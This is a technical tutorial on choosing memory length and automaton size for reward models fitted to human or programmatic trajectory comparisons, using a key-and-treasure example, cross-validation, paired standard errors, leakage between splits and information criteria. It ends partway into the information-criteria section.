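# Choosing memory length and automaton size in reward models fitted to trajectory comparisons

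## Reward models with memory and the comparisons they are fitted to

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Normally a designer writes the reward formula. This is hard for a task like scrambling an egg, where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. Instead, people can be shown samples of the agent's behaviour and asked which they prefer, and a "reward model" is then fitted to their answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who independently introduced it in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. The later, broader term is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now best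 known from the training of large language models.

The traditional reward model grades each step of behaviour separately. In a reward model with memory, the grade for a step can also depend on earlier steps. Memory is attractive because people watch behaviour unfold in order, and what they saw first may affect how they judge the rest. But a model with more memory always fits the collected comparisons at least as well as a model with less, so we cannot use the fit to decide how much memory to allow or whether the memory in a fitted model corresponds to anything in how people judge.

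### Segments, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A trajectory is the record of an agent's states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of one. A comparison consists of two segments and a label recording which one the labeler preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

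The labeler can be a program. Christiano and colleagues used one that always preferred the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. *RLAF* (2025) describes another, built on a finite automaton. It scores each trajectory by counting the subgoals completed in the prescribed order and subtracting a penalty for the distance to the next one, then prefers the trajectory with the higher score. Its preferences depend on history by construction, which we can't assume of a person's preferences.

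Getting from labels to rewards takes some assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Write x(t) for the state and action at step t, H for the number of steps in a segment, and S(A) for the score of segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

S(A) = r(x(1)) + r(x(2)) + … + r(x(H))

If two trajectories have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring trajectory's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

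Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all N comparisons, of the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. It is measured in nats. A model that predicts 50% every time gets −0.693 nats per comparison, and better models get closer to zero.

Labels give information only about differences in score. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions when both segments have the same length, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Because people sometimes make mistakes even in clear cases, they also assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. If one segment's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers it is then 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.731, or 71%.

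The function r above is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action, and the score adds up its values with equal weight. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that omitting discounting amounts to modeling the labeler as indifferent to when things happen in the clip. Nine years later, *SP3O* (2026) still describes the undiscounted sum as the assumption behind most existing work.

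### A key and a treasure

A small example shows what this assumption rules out. It simplifies a task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). In the original task, an agent moves around a plane and earns reward inside a treasure zone only if it has first picked up a key in another zone. The recorded state contains the agent's position but nothing about the key.

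Suppose each step is recorded only as K (key picked up), T (in the treasure zone) or O (neither). The labeler values a T at 1 if a K came earlier in the same segment, values everything else at 0, and chooses between segments according to the Bradley–Terry model. The segment K-O-T then scores 1 and T-O-K scores 0, so the labeler prefers K-O-T 73% of the time.

A Markov reward gives both segments the score r(K) + r(O) + r(T), so it predicts 50% whatever the three values are and however many labels are collected. On this pair, its expected log-likelihood is −0.693 nats per comparison, 0.11 below the −0.582 that the true probabilities achieve. Researchers hope for this kind of gain when they add memory to a model.

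### Three ways to give a reward memory

The simplest is a history window. The reward for a step depends on that step and the k steps before it:

r(t) = r(x(t−k), …, x(t−1), x(t))

With k = 0, this reduces to a Markov reward. Christiano and colleagues used a window for Atari games, where their reward was a function of the preceding four observations. If the behaviour consists of m distinct events, as in the example, a window is a table with m^(k+1) entries. With three events, the table has 3, 9, 27 and 81 entries for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, plus a few for the opening steps of a segment, which have fewer than k predecessors.

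A second possibility is to carry a summary of the past forward and update it at each step. In the notation of Early and colleagues,

h(t+1) = δ(h(t), s(t), a(t))

r(t) = R(s(t), a(t), h(t+1))

where h is the hidden state, which starts every segment at the same value h(0), and δ is the rule for updating it. For the key, one number is enough. It starts at 0, a K sets it to 1, other events leave it alone, and a T pays whatever h is. In practice δ is usually a recurrent neural network such as an LSTM, h is a list of numbers (the hidden units), and the training procedure has to find both δ and R from the labels. Early and colleagues fitted theirs to numerical totals for whole trajectories and had no comparisons, but the formula carries over: the same sum of rewards takes the place of S in the Bradley–Terry model.

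A reward machine makes the summary discrete. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a function that gives the next state, and a function that gives the reward. Both functions take the current state u and the current event e:

u(t+1) = δᵤ(u(t), e(t))

r(t) = δᵣ(u(t), e(t))

The key example needs n = 2 states.

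| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | K | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (no key yet) | T or O | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (key in hand) | T | u₁ | 1 |
| u₁ (key in hand) | K or O | u₁ | 0 |

A reward machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, so someone who knows the event and the machine's state needs no further history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a limitation of classical reward machines: they output fixed numbers and so cannot represent a noisy reward. This matters less with comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model already includes noise in the label.

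A reward machine's events come from a labelling function, which turns raw observations into symbols. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume this function is given in advance. Without K in the vocabulary, the machine could not express the key rule, so the choice of symbols partly determines the number of states before any fitting begins.

Different reward machines can give the same reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a domain in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. They draw three machines for it, one with no useful memory, one with three states and one with four. All three give 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. The extra states help an agent plan where to look but don't change any score, so no set of comparisons could distinguish the three machines. The only sensible way to count the states in a labeler's reward is therefore to count those in the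 smallest machine that gives that reward.

### Weights on steps are a different thing

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave up the Markov reward and the equal weighting of steps at once. Their score for a segment is

S(A) = Σₜ w(t; x(1), …, x(H)) · r(x(1), …, x(t))

A causal transformer, a neural network in which later inputs cannot affect earlier outputs, computes the reward r for step t from the segment up to t. An attention layer on top computes the weight w for step t from the whole segment, including what happens after t. The weights are always positive and add up to one. If the reward ignores history and every weight is 1/H, making the rewards H times as large recovers the standard model. Kim and colleagues report that agents trained on this reward did better on most of their control tasks than agents trained on the alternatives.

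Memory makes a step's value depend on what preceded it, while a weight changes how much the step counts toward the judgment of the whole segment. The two are easy to confuse because they can produce identical labels. For example, a labeler might ignore keys, give every T a value of 1, and count the last step double because it is freshest in mind. K-O-T then scores 2 and T-O-K scores 1. The lead of 1 gives a 73% preference for K-O-T, the same as in the key example, even though this labeler's reward is Markov. Discounting is another fixed weighting, which Christiano and colleagues mention as a reasonable option.

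The distinction matters in practice because Kim and colleagues train the agent on r alone, without w. The labels constrain only the products of r and w, so a flexible weight could encode the key rule by itself. It would be close to 1 on a T that follows a K and close to 0 on a T that doesn't, with r(T) = 1 in every case. For segments with a single visit to the treasure, this predicts the labels about as well as the two-state machine does. But an agent trained on that r would be rewarded for walking to the treasure without the key. So a Markov-looking r inside such a model is weak evidence that the labeler had no memory, and unequal weights are no evidence that the labeler had one.

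### What a single pair of segments leaves open

A window of one step can also rank K-O-T above T-O-K, but for a bad reason. If it gives a reward of 1 for any T that directly follows an O, K-O-T earns the reward and T-O-K doesn't, so the model predicts a 73% preference for K-O-T. But it also gives this reward to O-O-T, which visits the treasure without a key. Two further comparisons separate most of the candidates.

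| Reward | K-O-T over T-O-K | K-O-T over K-O-O | O-O-T over O-O-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeler (two-state machine) | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Markov, T pays 1 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Window k = 1, T pays 1 directly after O | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Markov, T pays 1, last step counts double | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Window k = 2, T pays 1 if K is in the window | 73% | 73% | 50% |

No choice of rewards lets a one-step window fit both of the last two comparisons. In each, the segments differ only in their final event, so the rewards for everything before it cancel. The difference in total reward is therefore the reward for "O then T" minus the reward for "O then O" in both comparisons, and the model must predict the same percentage for each. The labeler's answers are 73% and 50%. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best prediction a one-step window can make is 62% for both.

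Any number of additional labels for the original pair, K-O-T against T-O-K, would confirm the "O then T" rule, and so would a test on fresh labels for the same two segments. The rule's failure comes from a lack of variety in the segments, not from chance, so only other segments can expose it.

### Converting one kind of memory into another

The same behaviour can appear as a window, a hidden state or a machine, so their sizes are comparable up to a point. Any window of k steps over m events is a reward machine whose state is the list of the last k events, so it has up to m^k states (again ignoring the shorter lists at the start of a segment). With three events, a window of two steps gives up to 9 states and a window of five gives up to 243. Some of these states may be redundant, because different lists can lead to the same rewards from then on.

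In *Representation and Induction of Finite State Machines using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Clouse, Giles and colleagues proved that networks with a fixed input window represent exactly the "definite memory machines", those whose state follows from the last d inputs alone. Their d includes the current input, so d = k + 1. They also trained a network with ten past inputs and seven hidden units to imitate a machine over binary strings whose smallest form has 2,048 states. Given 12% of the 4,094 possible strings, the network classified all the others correctly. (The machine has 2^11 states because its output is attached to the state. A reward machine attaches its reward to the transition and would need at most 1,024.) Clouse and colleagues conclude that the number of states may be a poor predictor of how hard a machine is to learn, since a large machine can be easy if its structure suits the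 network.

The reverse conversion fails, because no finite window reproduces the two-state key machine on segments of every length. The argument is the same as for the table, but with more O's. Two segments each start with a K followed by k O's, and one ends with a T while the other ends with another O. A second pair is identical except that an O replaces the K. If the window at the last step covers only the k O's and the final event, the model has to give both comparisons the same probability, but the labeler's probability is 73% with the key and 50% without it. A longer window fails in the same way on longer segments.

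The problem disappears within segments of fixed length, because a window reaching back H − 1 steps covers the whole segment. For the three-step segments above, k = 2 is exact, although it needs a table of 27 entries where the machine needs two states. The problem returns when the agent is trained, because its episodes may be far longer than the labelled segments. Kim and colleagues feed their transformer the last H transitions at each step of training and use the final reward. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer model, slides a window along the trajectory in the same way. Whatever their attention mechanism, both are window models in use, so they cannot take account of a key picked up before the window began.

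*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) restates a known result, that a recurrent network can implement any finite state machine by matching neurons to states. Conversely, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) notes, in discussing early models of nerve cells, that a recurrent network of binary units is itself a finite automaton, with at most 2^b states for b units. Ten binary units could hold 1,024 states, but tracking the key takes only one unit. The number of hidden units therefore sets an upper limit on the memory in use, often a very loose one. This limit is hard to state for trained networks, because their units hold real numbers instead of zeros and ones.

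A recurrent network may also remember little more than a fixed window of recent inputs. Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, showed that small weights make the update a contraction, so two copies of the network in different hidden states move closer together at every step when given the same input. A definite memory machine can approximate such a network arbitrarily closely, and any definite memory machine can be simulated by a contracting network. For example, if a single hidden unit h loses half its value at each step and gains 1 at every K, the key's contribution shrinks to about 0.001 after ten O's and is effectively gone. The key rule requires two hidden states that stay apart through any number of O's. Networks that start training with small weights are therefore initially biased toward short windows, and training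 has to overcome that bias for them to remember a key.

### Why fit never falls, and what overfitting is

Each family is nested, meaning that larger models can represent any reward that smaller ones can. A table over the last k steps includes every table over the last k − 1 steps, since its entries need not depend on the oldest step. A machine with n + 1 states includes every machine with n, since one state can go unreached. A recurrent network includes its smaller versions, since the connections from the additional unit can be set to zero. Kim and colleagues note that their transformer can likewise represent a Markov reward by ignoring the history in its inputs.

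The best achievable log-likelihood on the fitted labels can't go down as memory grows, because the larger model can always reproduce the smaller one. An actual training run may not reach this best fit. It can stop early, get stuck, or include a penalty on large weights, so a bigger network sometimes ends up with a worse training score. The worse score is then a result of the training run and isn't evidence about the labeler.

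Suppose now that the labeler has no memory and is indifferent between K-O-T and T-O-K, but seven of ten labels on this pair favour K-O-T. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about one time in three. The Markov model has to predict 50%, which gives a log-likelihood of −6.93 for the ten labels. A model with a window of one step can predict 70% and gets −6.11. It gains 0.82 nats by fitting a preference for having the key first, which the labeler doesn't have.

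On new labels from the same indifferent labeler, the prediction of 70% yields −0.78 nats per comparison on average, against −0.69 for the Markov model. This is overfitting, because the additional memory has fitted accidents of the N labels, which improves the fit to those labels but worsens the prediction of new ones. This does not require an unusual sample, since the window fails to improve the fit only when the labels split five against five, which happens in a quarter of such samples.

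Reward models have ample room to overfit real data sets. Kim and colleagues fitted their transformer to as few as 100 comparisons on some tasks, far fewer than the network has parameters. Precautions against overfitting have varied. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the data (about 37%) and tuned a penalty on the weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which re-implemented the Preference Transformer for comparison, states that it used no validation to select the reward model.

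### Where an apparent need for memory comes from

When a model with memory beats a Markov reward on a set of comparisons, the simplest explanation is chance, as with the seven labels out of ten. More labels make chance less plausible but don't help rule out the other explanations.

The pattern may be real but have a cause other than the labeler's memory. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state can stand for a feature of the environment that the person can see but the recorded state lacks. If the video shows the agent carrying a key, the labeler can judge each frame on its own. The recorded events K, T and O don't show whether the agent is holding one, so the fitted reward has to reconstruct this from past events. Other such causes are unequal weights on the steps, as with the labeler who counts the last one double, and disagreement among labelers. *PrefMoE* (2026) objects that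 existing methods typically fit one reward model to everybody's labels, as if they came from a single consistent source.

Labelers may also be judging something other than the sum of rewards. *SP3O* discusses a 2022 proposal by Knox and colleagues that people respond to regret, meaning how good each action was compared with the best that could have followed. Regret depends only on the current state and action, so it does not require memory, but it can look like memory when the record is coarse. For example, a step toward the treasure is a good move with the key and a poor one without it, but both are recorded as O.

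The remaining possibility is memory in the judgment, where an earlier event changes how the labeler judges a later one even though the later one looks the same. Early and colleagues consider this the more interesting of their two interpretations of the hidden state, which they suggest might contain preferences about the order of events, a mood set by earlier scenes, or known biases in how people add up an experience. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that people watch a clip in sequence, so earlier events can influence how they rate later ones. *PrefMoE* makes the stronger claim that human preferences are often non-Markovian, but it takes this from earlier work to motivate its design and does not test it. These are good reasons to look for memory, but they don't establish that a particular fitted model has captured it. A labeler who remembers the key and one who sees it on the screen give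 the same answers, so a model fitted to K, T and O will arrive at the same two states for both. Separating the two cases requires a fuller record of the state or an experiment that changes what the labeler sees.

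## Choosing memory by how well held-out comparisons are predicted

The most direct way to test whether extra memory causes overfitting is to hold out some labels when fitting the model. Suppose we have 600 comparisons and want to choose a history window of 0 to 3 steps.

1. Set aside n = 100 comparisons at random, which leaves N = 500 for fitting.
2. Fit one reward to the 500 for each window, k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.
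3. For each of the 100 held-out comparisons, take the probability that each fitted reward gives to the segment the labeler chose, and take its natural logarithm.
4. Average these logarithms for each window. The average is the held-out log-likelihood, in nats per comparison.
5. Choose the window with the highest average, or the shortest window whose average comes close enough to the highest.

The same steps work for the hidden units of a recurrent network or the states of a reward machine.

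### Why log-likelihood and not accuracy

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen segment a probability above 50%. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how confident the model was. Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cross validation for model selection* that predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same score when the event happens. They recommend log-likelihood where this matters, because only the true probabilities maximise its expected value.

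Two models can have the same held-out accuracy even when one predicts preference probabilities better, as two comparisons from the key example show. The labeler prefers K-O-T to K-O-O 73% of the time and is indifferent between O-O-T and O-O-O. The two-state machine predicts both rates exactly, while a one-step window has to predict about 62% for both. If each comparison makes up half of the held-out data, both models have an accuracy of 62%, because they make the same choice on the first comparison and no model can exceed 50% on the second. Their held-out log-likelihoods are −0.638 for the machine and −0.666 for the window, an advantage of about 0.03 nats for the machine.

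The drawback of log-likelihood is that it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives the chosen segment a probability of 1% loses 4.6 nats on that comparison, which cancels an advantage of 0.03 nats on about 160 others. Christiano and colleagues assume that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the penalty because no predicted probability can fall below 5% and the loss on any comparison is therefore at most 3.0 nats. Checking accuracy as well still helps, because a large network with better accuracy but worse log-likelihood may rank segments well and be overconfident, which is a different fault from having learned a false rule.

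### Taking differences comparison by comparison

Most of the variation in these scores is unrelated to memory. When a labeler prefers one segment 73% of the time, even a perfect model scores −0.31 if the labeler picks that segment and −1.31 if the labeler picks the other. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.44 nats, so an average over 100 such comparisons has a standard error of 0.044. Two models that average −0.59 and −0.60 therefore seem impossible to tell apart.

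But both models meet the same surprising answers. For each held-out comparison i, we can subtract one model's log-probability from the other's:

D(i) = log P(label i, larger model) − log P(label i, smaller model)

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the D(i) divided by √n. If the models mostly agree, D(i) stays close to zero and the shared variation cancels. In the example below, this standard error is 0.011. Treating the two averages as independent would give 0.063, nearly six times as much.

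*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends this paired calculation. In one of its examples, the whole difference between two models came from 10 to 15 data points that one of them predicted badly. Sorting the D(i) shows whether a reward model's gain from memory is similarly concentrated. If it comes from a dozen comparisons, someone can watch those clips and see what they have in common.

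### How often memory wins by chance

Suppose the labeler has no memory and the larger model has p parameters the smaller one lacks. The false selection rate is how often a procedure still chooses the larger model. We can calculate this rate approximately for a single split.

The correct value of each extra parameter is zero, but fitting to N noisy labels gives it some error. We can choose the parameters' units so that each error δ(j) has mean zero and variance 1/N. On a new comparison, the difference between the models is then approximately

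D = δ(1)s(1) + … + δ(p)s(p) − ½ (δ(1)² + … + δ(p)²)

where s(j) measures how much a small increase in parameter j raises the log-probability of the label that came up. Over new labels, each s(j) has mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. The squared errors add up to about p/N, which gives two results:

- The larger model loses p/(2N) nats per comparison on average.
- The difference on a single comparison has a standard deviation of √(p/N), so the average over n comparisons has a standard error of √(p/(Nn)).

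The larger model wins when chance in the held-out labels outweighs its average loss. Measured in standard errors, the loss is

(p/(2N)) / √(p/(Nn)) = ½ √(pn/N)

With three events, moving from k = 0 to k = 1 enlarges the reward table from 3 entries to 9, so p = 6 if we leave out the special entries for opening steps. With N = 500 and n = 100, the larger model scores worse by 0.006 nats per comparison on average, with a standard error of 0.011. It scores better only when chance variation in its favor exceeds 0.55 standard errors, which happens about 29% of the time for a normal variable. If we select it only when it scores better by at least one standard error, the threshold rises to 1.55 standard errors and the false selection rate falls to about 6%.

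This calculation assumes that N is large compared with p, that the average over held-out labels is roughly normal, that the comparisons are independent, and that the Markov model is correct. It also replaces the sum of squared errors with its average. Allowing for the spread in that sum changes the two figures only slightly, to 30% and 7%.

It also assumes that the fit uses no penalty on large weights. A penalty shrinks the errors, which reduces the larger model's average loss faster than it reduces the noise. The false selection rate therefore rises towards 50%, although the margins of victory become tiny and the false memory does less harm.

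Models with more redundant parameters win by chance less often. A model with one redundant parameter wins 41% of the time with this split, while a two-step window (p = 24) beats the Markov reward 14% of the time and a three-step window (p = 78) about 2%, though the approximation is less reliable for that last figure. A model selected by chance therefore tends to be only slightly too large. Adding more candidates still makes a chance win more likely. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024), which selects among methods for estimating how well an agent will do, warns that a poor candidate from a large set can easily win by luck, particularly with little data.

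Adding labels in the same proportion does not lower the false selection rate, because the formula depends only on the ratio of N to n. With 5,000 comparisons for fitting and 1,000 held out, the rate is still 29%. The false memory worsens prediction only a tenth as much, but someone who wants to know whether the labeler has memory gets the wrong answer just as often.

### Cross-validation

A single split wastes information, since most labels never test anything. Cross-validation rotates the roles. It divides all M comparisons into V equal parts, or folds, and fits each model V times, leaving out a different fold each time. (The usual name is k-fold cross-validation, but k is the history window here.) Each label then gets one score from a model that was not fitted to it:

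held-out log-likelihood = (1/M) Σᵢ log P(label i, model fitted without the fold containing i)

Splitting the same 600 comparisons into six folds of 100 again leaves 500 for each fit. Under the same approximation, the larger model predicts better on average over V folds when an F statistic with p and p(V − 1) degrees of freedom exceeds (2V − 1)/(V − 1). The statistic compares the evidence for the extra parameters in all the labels together with how much that evidence varies between folds. For p = 6 and V = 6, the threshold is 2.2, and the false selection rate is about 7%.

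We also need to know how often each procedure selects memory when the labels depend on it, because a procedure that never selected memory would have a false selection rate of zero. Suppose that in one comparison in five, a Markov reward must assign even odds, but the labeler prefers one trajectory 73% of the time because of an earlier event. The ideal gain from memory is then 0.11 nats on those comparisons and 0.022 nats averaged over all comparisons. The table applies the same approximations to both cases, with p = 6 and 600 comparisons in total.

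| Procedure | Chooses memory when the labeler has none | Chooses memory when the labeler has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit 500, hold out 100, higher score wins | 29% | 76% |
| Same split, must win by one standard error | 6% | 38% |
| Fit 300, hold out 300, higher score wins | 11% | 80% |
| Same split, must win by one standard error | 1% | 44% |
| Fit 100, hold out 500, higher score wins | 0.3% | 29% |
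| Six-fold cross-validation, higher score wins | 7% | over 95% |

Six-fold cross-validation does far better than a single split of the same proportions, but it requires fitting each model six times. Using more folds helps little. The same formula gives a false selection rate of 10% for two folds, 7% for ten, and 6% for leave-one-out, where each comparison is its own fold. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a similar pattern from Zhang's 1993 analysis of linear regression, in which the chance of selecting the true model rose with the number of folds but barely changed beyond ten.

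None of these rates goes to zero as data accumulate. Shao proved in 1993, also for linear regression, that leave-one-out and related methods eventually include every variable that matters, but the probability that they include too many does not vanish. Lei (2025) explains why in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*. The correct model and a slightly overfitted one both have estimation errors of order 1/√n, where n is now the size of the whole data set, and a test on a number of points proportional to n cannot reliably distinguish them.

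Shao's remedy was to fit on a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, and test on the rest. The ratio n/N then grows without limit and the false selection rate goes to zero. This works poorly with only 600 comparisons, as the fifth row of the table shows. A model fitted to 100 of them loses 0.03 nats to estimation error, more than the 0.022 nats it could gain, so the procedure usually rejects memory that the labeler has.

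The best split therefore depends on the purpose. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) notes that leave-one-out can be the better choice for prediction, while ten-fold cross-validation often leaves too few points in each test to identify the true model. The same conflict arises outside data splitting. According to *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), a criterion such as AIC or BIC cannot both identify the true model when it is among the candidates and predict optimally when it is not. A team that only wants a useful reward for training an agent can tolerate a redundant step of history, but a team making a claim about how people judge needs to identify the correct memory length.

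### The one-standard-error rule

The usual correction is to choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best score. Breiman and colleagues proposed this rule for choosing the size of decision trees. In its original form, the standard error comes from the spread of the best model's own scores across folds.

That is the unpaired standard error, and using it can favour the simpler model far too much. In the example with real memory, it would be about 0.044 for 100 held-out comparisons, twice the total gain possible from memory. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in nuclear physics, where the task was to decide how many resonances a set of measurements contained. The original rule gave significantly too few. A modified rule that accounts for the correlation between models scored on the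 same data came close to the true number. The 6% and 38% in the table above are based on the paired standard error, which also accounts for this correlation.

The rule has a sensible aim. Yates, Richards and Brook (2021), in *Parsimonious model selection using information theory*, argue that overfitting in model selection comes mainly from uncertainty in the estimated scores, and that the choice of criterion matters less. But *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that the threshold of one standard error is a convention, and that a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 1.6 standard errors. In the 500/100 split, the higher threshold would cut false selections to under 2%, but it would find the real memory less than one time in five.

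The standard error is itself uncertain because folds share most of their fitting data, so their scores are not independent. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) found in simulations that the formula could be wrong by 50% to 100% in either direction, and by up to 40% with ten folds even in simple cases. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, 2020) also notes that the common estimate is often too small. In the 2021 simulations, the one standard error rule still usually improved the selection of variables when few of them mattered. It often did worse at prediction, although the difference was small on two real data sets.

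A more careful version replaces the single threshold with a confidence set, which contains every model whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the best, and then picks the smallest model in the set. Lei reports that this can identify the correct model in classical regression problems where ordinary cross-validation fails. For reward models, the set is worth reporting even if someone has to pick one member. If windows of 0, 1 and 2 steps are indistinguishable, reporting that is more accurate than concluding that the labeler remembers one step.

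### Leakage between the two sides

Choosing memory this way assumes that held-out comparisons are independent of the ones used for fitting. In preference data they often aren't, because researchers reuse a segment in several comparisons, cut many segments from one trajectory, and ask a few people for hundreds of labels each.

Suppose a labeler judges each frame on its own, but each segment's score also shifts up or down by 0.5 because of something the recorded states omit, such as an awkward camera angle in the video. If the states are detailed enough to distinguish every segment, a model with a window as long as the segment can store a separate value for each one. It learns a segment's shift once that segment has appeared in enough fitting comparisons.

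In held-out comparisons where a Markov reward gives each segment an equal chance of being preferred, the model gains 0.11 nats when the quirks differ, which happens half the time. Its average gain is therefore 0.055 nats, about nine times the 0.006 lost to redundant memory in the earlier example. With a random split, this gain would look like excellent evidence of memory, but it would disappear on new segments.

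Reusing segments across training and held-out comparisons does no harm if the reward is Markov in the recorded states and label errors are independent. Memorising segments then brings no advantage, because the error in one label carries no information about the error in another. Problems come from anything else the training and held-out comparisons share. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* cites a 1986 proof that cross-validation overfits when choosing how much to smooth a curve from positively correlated data. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation remains suitable and a correction for when it does not. With preference data, it is usually simpler to keep related comparisons on the same side of the split, and each way of grouping them tests something different.

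| Split by | A gain from memory then carries over to | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, at random | New pairings of familiar segments, judged by the same people | Segments, trajectories, labelers |
| Segment | New clips | Trajectories, including overlapping clips, and labelers |
| Trajectory | New behaviour | Labelers, and the agent that produced the behaviour |
| Labeler | New people | Segments and trajectories |

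Splitting by segment can discard many comparisons, because each comparison contains two segments. If we hold out 20% of the segments and the pairs were formed at random, only 4% of comparisons have both segments in the held-out set. Another 64% have both in the fitting set, and the remaining 32% have one in each and must be discarded. Out of 600 comparisons, that leaves 384 for fitting and 24 for testing. Researchers can avoid this loss by dividing the segments, or whole trajectories, into blocks before collecting labels, drawing each pair from within a block, and holding out whole blocks.

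Splitting by labeler requires no discarding of data, but it changes the uncertainty. With three labelers, the split tests whether a pattern found in two people holds for the third. The standard error should therefore come from the variation between people, so six hundred labels amount to three observations.

None of these splits guarantees enough variety. The false "O then T" rule from the key example would pass all of them if every segment in the data were a K-O-T or a T-O-K. Stricter options are to hold out particular sequences of events, or to fit on short segments and test on long ones. Testing on longer segments is especially useful for choosing memory, because the trained agent will run for much longer than the segments last.

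### Tuning inside the split

Each memory size also needs a weight penalty, a learning rate and a stopping point. Labels used to choose these settings are no longer held out. *Cross-validating model selection* (Fox and Monette, 2026) explains why cross-validating the chosen model afterwards doesn't fix this. A model selected on all the data already reflects every fold, so removing a fold and refitting gives a misleadingly good score. Larger models usually have more settings to tune, which gives more chances to inflate their scores.

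In nested cross-validation, each outer fold is used only for scoring, while an inner cross-validation on the remaining data chooses the penalty for each window length. With five outer folds, five inner folds, four window lengths and three penalties, this takes 300 inner fits and 20 refits. The 20 refits allow a fair comparison between window lengths, but the winner's score will still be slightly too high because we chose it for being the highest. An unbiased estimate of how well the winner predicts needs either labels that played no part in the choice or an inner loop that chooses the window too.

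Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, observe that many methods for fitting rewards to preferences stop training the reward when it reaches an accuracy threshold and use no validation criterion, because human labels are so hard to collect. In their own experiment with a Markov reward, agents performed worse when the reward had trained for too few or too many steps, and finding the right number would normally require a costly validation set.

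A fixed accuracy threshold is particularly unhelpful for comparing memory sizes, because a larger model can reach it by memorising labels, while a smaller one may need many more steps or never reach it. Poor tuning can also make the Markov model perform worse. Hejna and Sadigh's more carefully tuned version did far better on many tasks than the one in Kim and colleagues' comparison, so some of the apparent benefit of memory may have come from differences in tuning.

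### When a longer history is also more evidence

Even a well-run test on held-out human labels may vary something other than memory. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied people's votes between pairs of web applications written by language models. In one experiment, restricted to games, an AI agent played each game and recorded the screen. The researchers trained separate reward models on progressively longer prefixes of the recordings, using a Bradley–Terry loss and ten random seeds for each length. None of the models had access to the games' source code, and the researchers tested them all on the same 3,327 comparisons.

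| Frames from the start of the recording | Time covered | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 64.37% |
| 4 | 0.6 seconds | 67.84% |
| 26 | 5 seconds | 69.29% |

The first three additional frames add 3.5 of the 4.9 percentage points gained, and the remaining 22 add about 1.5. The reported error bars cover only the variation between seeds. All seeds are tested on the same 3,327 comparisons, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the limited size of the test set. For two models whose predictions differed on 15% of the comparisons, that uncertainty would be about 0.7 points, so the gain from the last 22 frames is plausible, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

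The curve measures the effect of more evidence rather than the effect of history length. A single frame doesn't show what happens when someone presses a key. Twenty-six frames can show whether the character moves, and even a Markov reward that scored each frame separately and added up the scores could benefit from that. Raising the resolution of a single screenshot barely changed agreement, which stayed between 64.85% and 65.27%.

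The labelers' own memory is barely relevant here. They voted after trying the games themselves and were not judging the agent's recordings, so they did not see events in the order of the recorded frames. To test memory, Chi and colleagues would need to give every model all 26 frames and vary only how many earlier frames the reward for each frame could depend on. They would also need labels from people who had watched those same recordings.

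## Information criteria for the length of the history window

Where cross-validation needs several fits to measure overfitting, an information criterion estimates it from a single fit to all N labels, by subtracting a charge for every free parameter from the fitted log-likelihood. If L is the log-likelihood summed over the N comparisons and p is the number of free parameters, the two usual criteria are

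AIC score = L − p

BIC score = L − (p/2) ln N

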